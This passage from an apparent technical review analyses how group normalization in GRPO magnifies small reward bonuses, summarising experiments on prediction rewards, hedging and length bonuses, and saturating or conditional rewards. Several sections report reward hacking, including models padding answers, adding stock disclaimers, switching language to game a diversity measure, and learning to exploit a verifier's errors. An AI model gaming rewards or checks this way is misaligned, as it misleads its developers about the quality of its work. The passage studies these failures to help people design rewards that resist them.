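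$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma}\right]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}=\frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\mathbb{E}[r]-\beta\sigma\,\mathrm{KL}\Big)-\frac{\mu}{\sigma}$$

For a given mean μ and standard deviation σ, the whitened reward has the same optimum as the original reward with a KL coefficient of βσ instead of β. With β = 0.04 and σ = 0.5, the effective coefficient is 0.02, and a bonus of 0.01 raises the trait's frequency from 2% to 3.3%. If σ later falls to 0.1 because the rewards become more alike, the coefficient drops to 0.004 and the same bonus raises the frequency to 20%. A developer can avoid this change by subtracting the KL penalty from the reward before whitening, so that σ divides both.

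For each method, the table shows how much higher the advantage is for a rollout with the bonus than for an equally good one without it. The values are for a hypothetical batch in which half of the rollouts in each group have the trait and half of all the answers are right.

| Method | Tied group, bonus 0.01 | Tied group, bonus 0.001 | Half-right group, bonus 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 2 | 2 | 0.02 |
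| GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Batch whitening | 0.02 | 0.002 | 0.02 |
| Separate normalization | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Normalizing each reward component separately kept the translation models writing Japanese, but it can also enlarge the influence of small bonuses. Suppose one component has a standard deviation of 1 and another, uncorrelated with it, has a standard deviation of 0.01. When GRPO normalizes their sum, the small component has a correlation of about 0.01 with the advantage. When each component is normalized separately, that correlation rises to about 0.71, the same as for the large one. A developer who chose the small scale deliberately has to apply the weights after normalization, as GDPO does, to keep the bonus's influence small.

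### An experiment in which a tiny reward took over

The most direct test of this algebra is *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026), a preprint by a single independent researcher. Wang trained language models as agents and gave them a small extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. This reward has nothing to do with style, but the experiment isolates the effect of the standard deviation more carefully than any of the experiments with trait bonuses.

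The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. Their main environment was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, with up to 50 steps per attempt. Completing a task earned 10 points and failing earned 0, with a penalty of 0.1 for an invalid action. At each step, the model also predicted features of its next observation, such as its location. A program scored the prediction between 0 and 1, and the model received λ times the change in this score since the previous step, with λ normally 0.1.

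When these small rewards are added up over an attempt, all but the first and last scores cancel, so the rewards can change the total by at most 0.1, or a hundredth of the reward for success. This resembles potential-based shaping, which by a known theorem leaves the best policy unchanged. But Wang points out that the theorem does not apply here, because the potential depends on the model's own predictions.

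The 4-billion-parameter model improved at first, but its success rate began to fall after about 45 training steps, and by step 85 it completed no tasks. It ended up predicting its observations perfectly while using all 50 steps in each episode. The title refers to the old puzzle of why a creature whose brain tries to minimize surprise, as some theories propose, doesn't go into a dark room, where nothing unexpected happens, and stay there.

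The explanation lies in groups where every attempt fails. Let C be the task reward that all the attempts share, sᵢ the accumulated prediction score of attempt i, and pᵢ its penalties for invalid actions. The total is then Rᵢ = C + λsᵢ − pᵢ. Proposition 1 in the paper states that if the prediction term supplies most of the variation in the group,

$$\lambda\sigma_s\gg\max(\sigma_p,\epsilon)\quad\Longrightarrow\quad A_i\to\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}$$

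where σ_s and σ_p are the standard deviations of the two terms and ε is the tiny constant in the divisor. This is the cancellation from the four-rollout example, with a condition attached. If the penalties vary more than the prediction rewards, they determine the advantages instead, and λ matters only when the two are of similar size.

A feedback loop makes this worse. An agent that stays where everything is predictable completes fewer tasks, so more groups contain only failures, and in those groups differences in reward again come only from prediction.

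Wang tried λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1, and all three models collapsed to a success rate of 1% or less. The lowest value should have done much less damage if the weight still mattered after normalization. The largest advantages in groups of failures were also similar, between 7.2 and 9.1, with no trend. This second result is weaker evidence, because normalized values have a standard deviation of 1 no matter which term dominates. At λ = 0.01, the penalties for invalid actions may have supplied much of the variation, and Wang acknowledges that these runs alone cannot separate their effect from that of the λ-weighted term. The comparison with ordinary training is more convincing, because those models had the same penalties and normalization but did not collapse.

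Other runs changed one component at a time. The table gives success rates for the 4-billion-parameter model, first averaged over the last six checks during training (32 tasks each), then on a larger test of 140 tasks.

| Prediction reward | Treatment of advantages | End of training | Larger test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | GRPO | 49.5% | 42.9% |
| Yes | GRPO | 1.0% | 0.7% |
| Yes | Without the standard deviation | 51.6% | 52.9% |
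| No | Without the standard deviation | 52.6% | 57.9% |
| Yes | GRPO, groups of failures left out | 39.6% | 40.7% |
| Yes | Each reward normalized separately | 31.2% | 27.9% |

Removing only the division by the standard deviation took the model from almost total failure to the level of ordinary training. At its original scale, the prediction reward did no harm, but it did not contribute to this recovery, because the model did at least as well without it (fourth row).

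Leaving out the groups of failures while keeping the division also prevented the collapse, which supports the claim that the damage came from tied groups. This method discarded 23% to 77% of the data at each step, yet the model scored only about two points lower on the larger test than it did with ordinary training.

Separate normalization also prevented the collapse, but the model did worse than with no prediction reward. It limited the prediction reward's normalized contribution to the size of λ. The reward contributed less to the advantages than in the run without the standard deviation, roughly 0.07 compared with 0.1, so size alone does not explain the harm. Wang attributes the harm to the normalization within each group, which still enlarges the signal where it varies least.

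Comparisons between algorithms also showed that the division caused the collapse. Training collapsed with a variant of GRPO that groups individual steps but keeps the division. It did not collapse with PPO or with RLOO, which subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts without dividing. With batch whitening, the model reached 48.4%, compared with 55.2% for the same method without the prediction reward. Each result comes from a single run, so the seven-point gap may be chance, but PPO, RLOO and batch whitening all avoided falling to zero.

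Wang could not undo the collapse by removing the division. After another 50 steps of training without it, the collapsed model still completed no tasks, so training had no successes to reinforce. Slowly reducing λ to zero did not help either, because the decline began while λ was still about 0.07. Reducing it quickly, before the decline began, gave a success rate of 40.1%.

### How much applies to style

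The algebra applies to any reward with a small added term, including a style bonus, but the total collapse depended on features that many style bonuses lack.

The feedback loop needs a behaviour that lowers success, as when an agent that avoids surprises cannot finish its tasks. A model that opens with a compliment can still solve the problem that follows, so a compliment bonus could determine the training signal in tied groups without creating more of them. A brevity bonus is closer to Wang's case, because a model that cuts its reasoning short fails more often and produces more groups in which only brevity counts.

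A style bonus given once per response cannot produce advantages as extreme as a bonus given at every step, because fewer values are normalized together. The software pooled the rewards from every step of every attempt in a group, up to about 200 values, before normalizing them. One value out of 200 can be about 14 standard deviations from the mean, but in a group of 16 responses with one reward each, no value can be more than 3.9 standard deviations away.

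The model can control a style bonus, which is also what made the prediction reward dangerous. In one run, Wang replaced the prediction scores with random numbers of the same variance. Success fell to 23.4%, a large loss from noise alone, but the model did not get stuck at zero. Unlike a trait bonus, a random reward gives the model no behaviour to converge on.

The pressure from a bonus lasts only as long as the trait keeps varying. According to the paper's second proposition, a reward stops contributing once all the rollouts in a group earn the same amount of it. A bonus for including a compliment therefore has no further effect on training once every response includes one. A bonus for the number of caveats usually keeps having an effect, because some response will nearly always contain more than the others. The most cautious rollout in a tied group then gets a full-sized advantage, however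 cautious the model has already become.

A small bonus can dominate even when task scores are not exactly tied. Wang repeated the experiment in WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent gets a score between 0 and 1 for how well its purchase matches a request. On a small version of the shop, success was 60.4% with ordinary training, 1.0% with the prediction reward, and 59.4% with the prediction reward but without the division. The purchase scores rarely tied exactly, but within a group they were similar enough for the prediction reward to dominate. Learned reward models for open-ended writing carry the same risk because their fine-grained scores often differ only slightly.

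Eleven runs with the prediction reward and ordinary group normalization failed, so the basic result is hard to dismiss. But most of the comparisons that explain it had one run each, and all used Qwen3 models. Some of the predictions Wang recorded before the runs finished were wrong. The smallest model collapsed first, as predicted, but the largest collapsed before the middle one. Doubling the group size from 4 to 8 delayed the collapse, but doubling it again to 16 did not.

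### Noise in nearly tied groups

When rewards come from a learned model, the small differences in a nearly tied group may not reflect real differences between the responses. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats a response's reward as its true value f plus random error with variance τ². The variance of the rewards in a group is then about Var(f) + τ², and dividing by the group's standard deviation scales this total to 1 for every prompt.

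Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 0.1 on every prompt, while the true values have a standard deviation of 1 on one prompt and 0.05 on another. After normalization, the error has a standard deviation of 0.10 on the first prompt and 0.89 on the second. Normalization doesn't change the ratio of signal to noise on either prompt, but it makes the noisy prompt count as much as the informative one. Liu and colleagues, whose 2025 method Dr. GRPO removes the division by the standard deviation from GRPO, had already observed that this division gives extra weight to prompts where nearly all answers are right or nearly all are wrong.

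Li and colleagues tested the effect on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, using a learned reward model to score quality. In some runs they multiplied the quality score by a measure of how much a response differed from the others in its group. One measure counted four-word sequences that appeared in no other response, and another used a classifier to determine whether two responses meant the same thing. They used GPT-4o to compare the models' answers, adjusting for length, and separately counted distinct answers to the same prompt.

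| Reward | Win rate with division | Win rate without | Distinct answers with division | Distinct answers without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 48.7% | 52.6% | 2.08 | 2.28 |
| Quality × new word sequences | 48.5% | 53.8% | 2.79 | 3.59 |
| Quality × difference in meaning | 51.6% | 55.2% | 3.35 | 5.49 |

Removing the division improved every figure in the table. On a separate set of creative-writing prompts, it helped with the first two rewards but made no clear difference with the third. The gain with the quality reward alone is the clearest evidence about noise, because that reward included no other term. In the other runs, the division may also have enlarged small differences in the diversity measure.

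Errors do the most damage when they reverse the sign of an advantage, since training then encourages a response that it should discourage. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calculate how large a change in the reward model would cause this. They consider changes only to its final layer, which turns an internal description h of a response into a score. For response j, the smallest such change is

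$$\Delta_j=\frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j-\bar h\rVert}$$

where h̄ is the group's average description. The sign is least reliable when a response looks very different from the rest of the group to the reward model but gets nearly the same score. Their method gives such responses less weight in training.

Dividing all the advantages in a group by the same number does not change their signs, so the signs are no more or less reliable, but it increases the effect of a wrong one. If the reward model wrongly puts a response 0.002 above the group's average, the response's advantage is 0.002 without the division, which hardly matters, but may be 1 with it. Ono and colleagues leave out the division in their main method, so their results do not measure this difference.

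*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* also turned the division off. Its reward averaged a rubric score, a judge's overall score, and the share of automatic checks passed on requirements such as length and required words. A language model gave the first two scores, and such scores can differ slightly between equally good answers.

Some developers replace scores with comparisons. *Pref-GRPO* (2025), a method for image generators, uses preferences between images in the same group. This helps with near-ties only if the judge is close to undecided when two images are nearly equal. A judge that consistently prefers the higher-scoring image, even when the gap is 0.001, would give four images win rates of 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Its comparisons discard the size of the gaps before the division.

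### How the division changes the best answer

The division keeps the ranking within each group, so it can change what the model finally learns only when different groups favour different behaviour. The preamble example showed this for groups from different prompts. Groups from a single prompt can also favour different behaviour if the outcome is random or the reward depends on the other rollouts.

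Suppose a model forecasts an event that has a 70% chance of happening. Its reward is minus the Brier score, which is the squared error of its stated probability, so an honest forecast should score highest on average. In each group, half of the rollouts give 70% and half give 100%. If the event happens, the 70% rollouts score −0.09 and the 100% rollouts score 0. If it doesn't, they score −0.49 and −1. The honest forecast scores 0.09 lower in 70% of cases and 0.51 higher in the rest, so its average score is 0.09 higher.

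Group normalization turns both gaps into 2. Claiming certainty now scores 2 higher in 70% of groups and 2 lower in 30%, an average advantage of 0.8. The scoring rule discourages false certainty by making the occasional loss large, but dividing by the standard deviation makes that loss the same size as the gains. Bereket and Leskovec reported in *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) that GRPO produced overconfidence on random outcomes, and Wang cites their work as evidence that removing the standard deviation fixes the problem.

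Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, studied a prompt with four possible answers, worth 1, 0.5, 0.2 and 0. Each rollout also earned a diversity bonus equal to the share of the other rollouts in its group that gave a different answer. With groups of four and no division by the group's standard deviation, training should settle at a policy that gives the best answer 87.5% of the time. With the division, that should fall to 68.6%. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model with the division, it gave the best answer 69.5% of the time.

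The shift follows from how groups are weighted. At both of these policies, only the two best answers survive, so call them A and B. In a group with one A and three Bs, A scores 2 and B scores 0.83. With two of each, A leads by 0.5. With three As and one B, B's rarity puts it ahead, 1.5 to 1.33. If f is the probability of A, the pushes towards A and B are equal without the division when

$$14(1-f)^2+12f(1-f)=2f^2$$

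which gives f = 0.875. With the division, the size of each lead no longer matters, and the condition becomes

$$4\sqrt3\,(1-f)^2+12f(1-f)=4\sqrt3\,f^2$$

with the solution f = 0.686. B's narrow lead in the last kind of group now counts as much as A's wide lead in the first. The direction and size of the shift depend on the group size. With six rollouts, the best answer's share hardly changes, and with eight it falls from 79.2% to 71.3%.

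In this example the division happens to help, because it moves training towards the policy that maximizes the group's average reward, which would give the best answer only 54% of the time. Training falls short of that policy because subtracting the group's mean is a mistake when the reward depends on the group. A rollout that differs from the others raises their diversity bonuses as well as its own, so it raises the mean that GRPO subtracts from its reward. With four rollouts, the bonus has a third of its proper effect, and with two it has none, because both always receive the same bonus.

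Removing the division by the standard deviation therefore does not fix diversity rewards. Gao and colleagues trained a model to answer survey questions in the same proportions as people in a given country. With two rollouts per question, the model converged on the majority's answer. Its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.51 with the division and 0.49 without it. When they credited each rollout for its effect on the whole group, the error fell to 0.08.

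### Reasons to keep the division

Dividing by the group's standard deviation is meant to help a model learn from problems it rarely solves. When one of 16 rollouts is right, its advantage is 3.87, compared with 1 for each right answer when half are right. Without the division, these advantages would be 0.94 and 0.5, so a rare success would count less than twice as much as a routine one, instead of nearly four times as much. Wang cites theoretical work by Ge and colleagues from 2026 showing that the division can speed up convergence, and accepts this where the variation within a group reflects performance on the task. Li and colleagues also expect the division to help when rewards are reliable, but found that it made little difference on mathematics problems with a reward of 0 or 1. In that setting, a group whose answers are all right or all wrong has no variation to enlarge, but adding even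 a tiny style bonus would change this.

Enlarging a small reward can also be useful. In NVIDIA's tool-calling runs, GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation never produced the required layout. When other software depends on a layout, every response should use it, so it helps if the method pushes its frequency to 100% regardless of the reward's weight. The same push is harmful for a trait that should appear only sometimes, or only in moderation.

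A developer who wants to keep the division can limit the damage by dropping groups in which the main reward is tied, as Wang's partly successful run did, but this discards data. Another option is to make the constant in the divisor much larger. If it were 0.1 instead of one millionth, the bonus of 0.01 in a tied group would give advantages of about ±0.05 instead of ±1, while a group with half of its answers right would still get about ±0.83. This would bring the bonus much closer to its intended size and keep the adjustment between hard and easy problems, although the right constant would depend on the scale of the main reward.

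A bonus restored to its intended size can still be a poor measure of the trait. Li and colleagues' method omits the division by default, but when they used it on mathematics problems with the reward for new word sequences, the model often exploited the measure by switching to another language or remarking on how difficult the problem was. Both are easy ways to write something that no other response contains. The measure was multiplied by correctness, so a wrong answer earned nothing for being different, but average accuracy was still lower than with training on correctness alone (22.5% compared with 23.4%).

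## Caps, saturating bonuses and bonuses conditional on quality

Fixing the normalization gives a bonus the influence its weight implies, but a linear bonus still grows with every added caveat. Developers can limit the bonus by capping it at a chosen level, letting it flatten gradually, or giving it only to answers that pass a quality test.

### A cap on the hedging bonus

In the thawed-chicken example, answers A, B and C have quality scores of 1.0, 0.7 and 0 and hedging scores of 0.3, 1.0 and 2.0. If the bonus stops growing at a hedging score of 1.0, B and C earn the same bonus, so C, which consists only of caveats, always scores 0.7 less than B. But B still overtakes A at w = 0.43, as it did without the cap. At w = 1, B now gets 98% of the probability, whereas C got 95% without the cap.

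If the cap is 0.3, all three answers earn the same bonus and A wins at any weight. The bonus still encourages a caveat, because an answer without one would earn no bonus. However, 0.3 is the right cap only because this question needs one short condition. A question about combining two medicines might need far more, which a bonus capped at 0.3 would not encourage. In *LEASH*, Li, Ma and colleagues similarly argue that fixed length penalties are hard to tune and do not adapt as the model's reasoning changes.

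A cap does not stop imitation either. Answer D, which is A plus a stock disclaimer, has a quality of 0.9 and a hedging score of 1.0. With the cap at 1.0, D receives the full bonus and still overtakes A at w = 0.14. The lower cap keeps A ahead of D only because A already receives the maximum bonus. If an answer lacked the useful condition, adding a stock disclaimer would earn the bonus just as easily as adding the condition.

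*TRACE* (2026) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems with a reward for how well its reasoning was structured as an argument. With that reward alone, the reasoning shrank to a single claim with minimal evidence. When the researchers also controlled length, the model instead wrote reasoning that was well structured but factually irrelevant. Adding a reward for accuracy reduced both problems, but these experiments were preliminary and the paper gives no figures for them.

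Capping a penalty, unlike capping a bonus, can weaken the protection against extreme responses. *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) trains a model to write like real users and applies no length penalty if a response is within a band around the real one's length, such as 0.8 to 1.1 times as long. Outside the band, the penalty grows linearly up to a maximum of 0.25 or 0.40, depending on the kind of text. Once a response reaches the maximum, making it longer adds no further penalty. A limit of 1,024 tokens kept the excess small in those runs, but a capped penalty without such a limit would leave very long responses unchecked.

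### A log-sigmoid reward

A gradual limit is easier to justify when the reward comes from a learned model, because very high scores are the ones that such a model is least able to judge. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, an early study of the idea, replaced the reward r with

$$u=\log\sigma(r-r_{\mathrm{ref}}),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

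where r_ref is the score of an answer that is good enough. The slope of u is 1 − σ(r − r_ref). It is close to 1 for poor answers, exactly one half at the reference, and close to zero far above it.

In their example, people prefer one answer to the reference 99% of the time and another 99.9% of the time. With a KL coefficient of 1, training on r multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 10, although few readers would notice the difference between the two answers. Training on u multiplies the odds by 1.01.

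The reward can rise at most log 2 above its value at the reference answer, so training can multiply the odds of an answer relative to the reference answer by at most 2^(1/β). This factor is 2 for β = 1 but about 1,000 for β = 0.1, so a bounded reward still needs a reasonably strong KL penalty.

Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO to be helpful or harmless, and compared the transformed reward with the raw one at many strengths of the KL penalty. Two judges that had not supplied the training reward preferred the outputs trained on the transformed reward at every distance from the starting model. The raw helpfulness reward had led the model to write more lists, and the raw harmlessness reward had led it to tell people more often to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer, which is similar to the caveats-only answer. Both behaviors were less common under the transformed reward.

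For helpfulness, the researchers sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and trained a predictor of the 85th percentile of their scores, which they used as the reference. Using zero as the reference for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward.

A developer could set a hedging cap in the same way, separately for each prompt. If the starting model already hedged more about the medicines than about the chicken, the cap would allow more hedging about the medicines. But the percentile measures what the starting model does, so the cap would be too high if that model hedged too much.

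### A sigmoid reward, and some rivals

*Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (Fu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) drops the logarithm from the log-sigmoid and uses σ(r − r_ref), averaged over several reference answers. This is the reward model's estimate of how often people would prefer the new answer to a reference answer. It stays between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid has no lower limit. It rises fastest at the start of training, when the policy's answers resemble the references, and then levels off.

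The experiment compared the sigmoid with the raw reward and seven other remedies, using a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with PPO. The table shows some of the results after one pass through the data. DeepSeek-V3 judged both tests, and the win rates are against the starting model, adjusted for length.

| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50.0% | 4.56 |
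| Raw | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running mean | 0.0% | 1.26 |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% | 4.82 |
| Rescaled by the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Clipping, which caps the reward, failed completely, probably because its ceiling depended on the average reward and so rose as the policy learned to score higher. In a separate test, Fu and colleagues imposed fixed ceilings, such as min(r, 5.0), and found that a lower ceiling reduced the exploitation.

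The rescaled reward came a close second even though it does not level off. It is divided by the range of scores seen so far, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger. If the raw scores covered 20 points, this would be equivalent to raising the KL coefficient from 0.005, the value in these runs, to 0.1. Fu and colleagues also found that a higher KL coefficient improved the win rate under the raw reward. Some of the sigmoid's benefit may therefore come from making the reward smaller, since its slope is never more than one quarter.

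The log-sigmoid did worse here than in the 2024 experiments. Fu and colleagues compared the methods at a single KL coefficient, so their table does not show whether it would have done better with a stronger penalty.

In their further tests, the sigmoid prevented a collapse on two larger models, but a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model improved steadily with or without it. The sigmoid had a smaller effect under GRPO. This fits their view that much of the benefit comes from steadying PPO's second network, which GRPO lacks. Under GRPO, even a bounded reward can dominate a tied group. They also say that the sigmoid did little to improve the best version of the model reached during training. It mostly kept the model good for longer, so the developer did not have to stop training at exactly the right moment.

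These experiments transformed the whole reward rather than a separate bonus. A saturating bonus protects against C for the same reason, since a second unit of hedging adds almost nothing to the reward, but it still rewards an easy disclaimer.

### Length thresholds in Phi-4-reasoning

Microsoft used several limits together for Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a 14-billion-parameter model that it trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. Abdin, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report*, wanted short responses when the answer was right and more thought when it was wrong. For a response of L tokens, the accuracy part of the reward is

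$$R_{\mathrm{acc}}=\begin{cases}0.5+0.25\,(1+\cos\pi\rho_+) & \text{if correct}\\[1ex]-0.5-0.25\,(1+\cos\pi\rho_-) & \text{if wrong}\end{cases}$$

Here ρ₊ is zero up to 25,600 tokens and then rises to 1 at the limit of 31,744, while ρ₋ is L/3,702, capped at 1. Two format rules override the formula, even when the answer is correct.

| Response | Accuracy reward |
|---|---|
| Correct, up to 25,600 tokens | 1.0 |
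| Correct, at 31,744 tokens | 0.5 |
| Wrong, 3,702 tokens or more | −0.5 |
| Wrong, close to zero tokens | −1.0 |
| No marker that ends the response | −0.5 |
| Missing or incorrect tags around the reasoning | −1.0 |

Length has no effect on the reward between 3,702 and 25,600 tokens. This removes most of the incentive for padding under the earlier cosine reward, which gave wrong answers a higher score the longer they were, until they reached the limit. Among answers in the required format, every correct one also scores at least 1 point more than every wrong one, so changing the length of a wrong answer cannot make it outscore a correct one.

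The overrides make correct formatting a condition for any credit. A correct answer with faulty tags scores −1.0, which is lower than the score for a properly formatted wrong answer of almost any length. With an additive format bonus, the same answer would still earn credit for correctness and would lose only the bonus.

The full reward is 8/13 of the accuracy part plus 1/13 of a repetition penalty, which is about −1 when a looping five-word phrase fills the response. Lengthening a wrong answer from almost nothing to 3,702 tokens raises the reward by 0.5 × 8/13, or 0.31, while filling it with the loop lowers the reward by only 0.08. Padding a wrong answer would therefore still increase the reward below the lower threshold. This probably mattered little in practice, because Microsoft had already trained the model on long worked solutions.

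During training, wrong answers lengthened faster than correct ones. Abdin and colleagues attribute this to the higher reward for longer wrong answers, but their formula gives no extra reward beyond 3,702 tokens, so it cannot explain growth above that length. Harder problems may have needed longer attempts. The training objective may also have contributed, because it averages over the tokens in each response and so corrects each token of a long wrong answer less strongly. *DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University, attributes an unhealthy growth in length to this kind of averaging.

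Reinforcement learning raised accuracy on AIME 2025 from 63.1% to 78.0%, and the model's responses across a range of tasks became about 1.5 times as long. The Microsoft researchers did not train a version with a plain correctness reward, so the gain is not evidence for these thresholds. They found that AIME accuracy during training correlated strongly with response length but only weakly with reward.

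### Overlong answers in DAPO and Kimi k1.5

The penalty in *DAPO* leaves more room. It applies equally to right and wrong answers, but only near the length limit:

$$R_{\mathrm{length}}=\begin{cases}0 & L\le 16{,}384\\[1ex]-\dfrac{L-16{,}384}{4{,}096} & 16{,}384<L\le 20{,}480\\[1ex]-1 & L>20{,}480\end{cases}$$

*Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) notes that the researchers added this penalty to a reward of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, so a correct answer at the limit scores 0, which is still higher than the score for a short wrong answer. If a developer scored wrong answers 0 and left the penalty unchanged, a correct answer at the limit would tie with a short wrong one. The paper avoids this tie by halving the penalty when it switches to a scale of 0 to 1.

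Adding the penalty raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 38% to 41%, a gain of about one problem. An earlier change, which ignored truncated responses instead of penalizing them, had raised it from 30% to 36%. Each change was tested on top of the earlier ones, so its gain may depend on them.

*VL Norm* (2025) found no benefit from either change on a number puzzle with a 3-billion-parameter model. The penalty produced the shortest responses, which according to the paper limited exploration and performance. In *DLER* (2025), Liu, Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA returned to the simplest length penalty, which cuts responses off, and concluded that accuracy falls because of inadequate optimization, not because the penalty is too crude. If so, it may be better to improve the optimization before trying a more elaborate penalty.

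Moonshot AI's *Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) uses no fixed number of tokens. It compares each response with the shortest and longest in its group:

$$\lambda=0.5-\frac{L-L_{\min}}{L_{\max}-L_{\min}}$$

A correct response earns λ, and a wrong one earns the smaller of 0 and λ. This term is multiplied by a weight and added to the correctness reward. It can raise the reward of the shortest correct response by up to 0.5 times the weight, but it never raises the reward of a wrong response. At any weight below 2, the longest correct response still scores higher than every wrong one. Moonshot's researchers trained without the term at first because it could slow early progress.

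λ always stays between −0.5 and 0.5, but it rewards shorter answers no matter how short they already are. The shortest response in a group gets the top value whether it has 5,000 tokens or 50, so only a loss of correctness can stop responses from getting shorter. The formula also exaggerates small differences. If some responses in a group have 1,000 tokens and the rest have 1,001, the extra token lowers λ from 0.5 to −0.5.

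One very long response causes the reverse problem. If four responses are 1,000, 1,200, 1,400 and 16,000 tokens long, the first three get nearly equal scores of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.47. *ERR+* (2026) keeps Moonshot's treatment of wrong answers but measures length in standard deviations from the group's mean and passes the result through tanh, an S-shaped function with values between −1 and 1. It argues that this protects the other responses from an outlier. But the outlier also increases the standard deviation, so the first three responses in this example would still get about 0.54, 0.52 and 0.50.

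Microsoft rewarded Phi-4-reasoning-plus for lengthening very short wrong answers, while Moonshot penalized Kimi k1.5 for longer wrong answers. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) warns that Moonshot's approach may intensify reward hacking, because a model can raise its score just by writing less, and says that rewarding brevity only in correct answers keeps accuracy higher.

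### Adding, multiplying and conditioning

When a hedging bonus is added to the quality score, each unit of hedging makes up for the same loss of quality, however good the answer is. Multiplying the bonus by quality makes the reward q + wqt, where q is quality, t is the amount of hedging and w is the bonus's weight. Hedging then adds less to the reward in a poor answer and nothing in a useless one. A conditional bonus is similar but all-or-nothing, since an answer gets the bonus only if its quality is high enough.

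The table applies each design to the chicken example and shows the weight at which one answer starts to score higher than another. The saturating bonus is wσ(5(t − 0.3)), and the conditional bonus applies only when quality is at least 0.8.

| Hedging bonus | B overtakes A | C overtakes B | D overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.14 |
| Capped at 1.0 | 0.43 | never | 0.14 |
| Capped at 0.3 | never | never | never |
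| Saturating | 0.64 | 24 | 0.21 |
| Multiplied by quality | 0.75 | never | 0.17 |
| Conditioned on quality | never | never | 0.14 |

Every alternative to the linear bonus rules out C, at least at weights a developer would plausibly choose. The alternatives other than the lower cap do little about D, the superficial imitation, because D is a fairly good answer with a high hedging score. Distinguishing its disclaimer from a useful caveat would require a better measure of hedging.

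For answers that are simply right or wrong, multiplying and conditioning are the same thing. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) describes one such reward, in which a wrong answer scores 0 and a correct one scores

$$1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\bar L}{s_L}\right)$$

where L̄ and s_L are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct responses to the same prompt, and α is at most 1. A correct answer always scores above zero, however long it is. The conditioned length bonus in *GDPO* has the same property.

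Even when only correct answers can get a bonus for being short, a long correct answer can end up with a negative advantage. Suppose wrong answers score 0, long correct ones 1 and short correct ones 1 + b. If a share p of the group is correct and nearly all of those answers are short, the group's mean is about p(1 + b). The long correct answer scores below that mean once p exceeds 1/(1 + b), which is two thirds when b is 0.5. In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) reports the same threshold for the length reward he used on a 10-billion-parameter model. He proves that the advantage changes sign, observes this in training, and fixes it with a one-line clamp.

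Giving the longer correct answer a negative advantage is arguably appropriate under this reward, since the problem has a shorter correct answer. It is harmful if the model also learns to avoid long solutions on hard problems. Setting negative advantages of correct answers to zero would prevent the direct penalty, but training would still reinforce the short answers.

Multiplying also fails if the quality score has no natural zero. If a learned reward model gives both a short and a long version of a bad response −2, and a length penalty halves the long version's score, the long version gets −1 and outscores the short one. Adding a constant to every quality score can also change the ranking under a multiplicative reward, though not under an additive one. If the reward model scored every answer in the chicken example 10 points higher, B would overtake A at a weight of 0.04 instead of 0.75, and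 C would win from about 0.08.

Wang and colleagues solve this by turning each score into a probability that the answer beats a reference. The sum of their log-sigmoid rewards is the logarithm of the product of these probabilities, so maximizing it favours answers that are good in every respect. In their example, an answer that beats the helpfulness and harmlessness references 90% of the time each has the same sum of raw scores as one that beats them 45% and 99% of the time, but the products of the probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45. In training, the transformed sum beat the best of nine weighted sums of raw scores. It also did better when the researchers only picked the best of several samples. There was little reward hacking to prevent in that setting, so combining the goals this way seems to help even apart from preventing reward hacking. The derivation assumes that the judgments of helpfulness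 and harmlessness are independent for a given answer.

### When the quality check can be fooled

A bonus conditional on correctness depends on how accurately correctness is checked. A wrong answer that passes the check receives both the correctness reward of 1 and a bonus of up to w, so the condition increases what a wrong answer gains by passing the check from 1 to as much as 1 + w.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how quickly a model can learn to exploit a verifier's errors. The experiment used GRPO and models that already exploited these errors some of the time. Over 20 short rounds, with only 320 sampled responses in each run, the share of test answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. By the end, a length or style bonus given only to answers the verifier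 accepted would have gone almost entirely to wrong answers.

Moonshot's researchers faced a milder version of the problem with Kimi k1.5, because a program cannot always recognize that two mathematical expressions are equal. They trained one model to judge answers directly and another to reason before judging. In manual spot checks, the first was correct about 84.4% of the time and the second about 98.5%, and they used the second.

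That difference matters most on hard problems. Suppose the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, and the checker is equally likely to err on right and wrong answers. With the less accurate checker, 78% of the answers that earned the reward would be wrong, compared with 22% with the more accurate one. Training can then increase whatever those wrong answers have in common.

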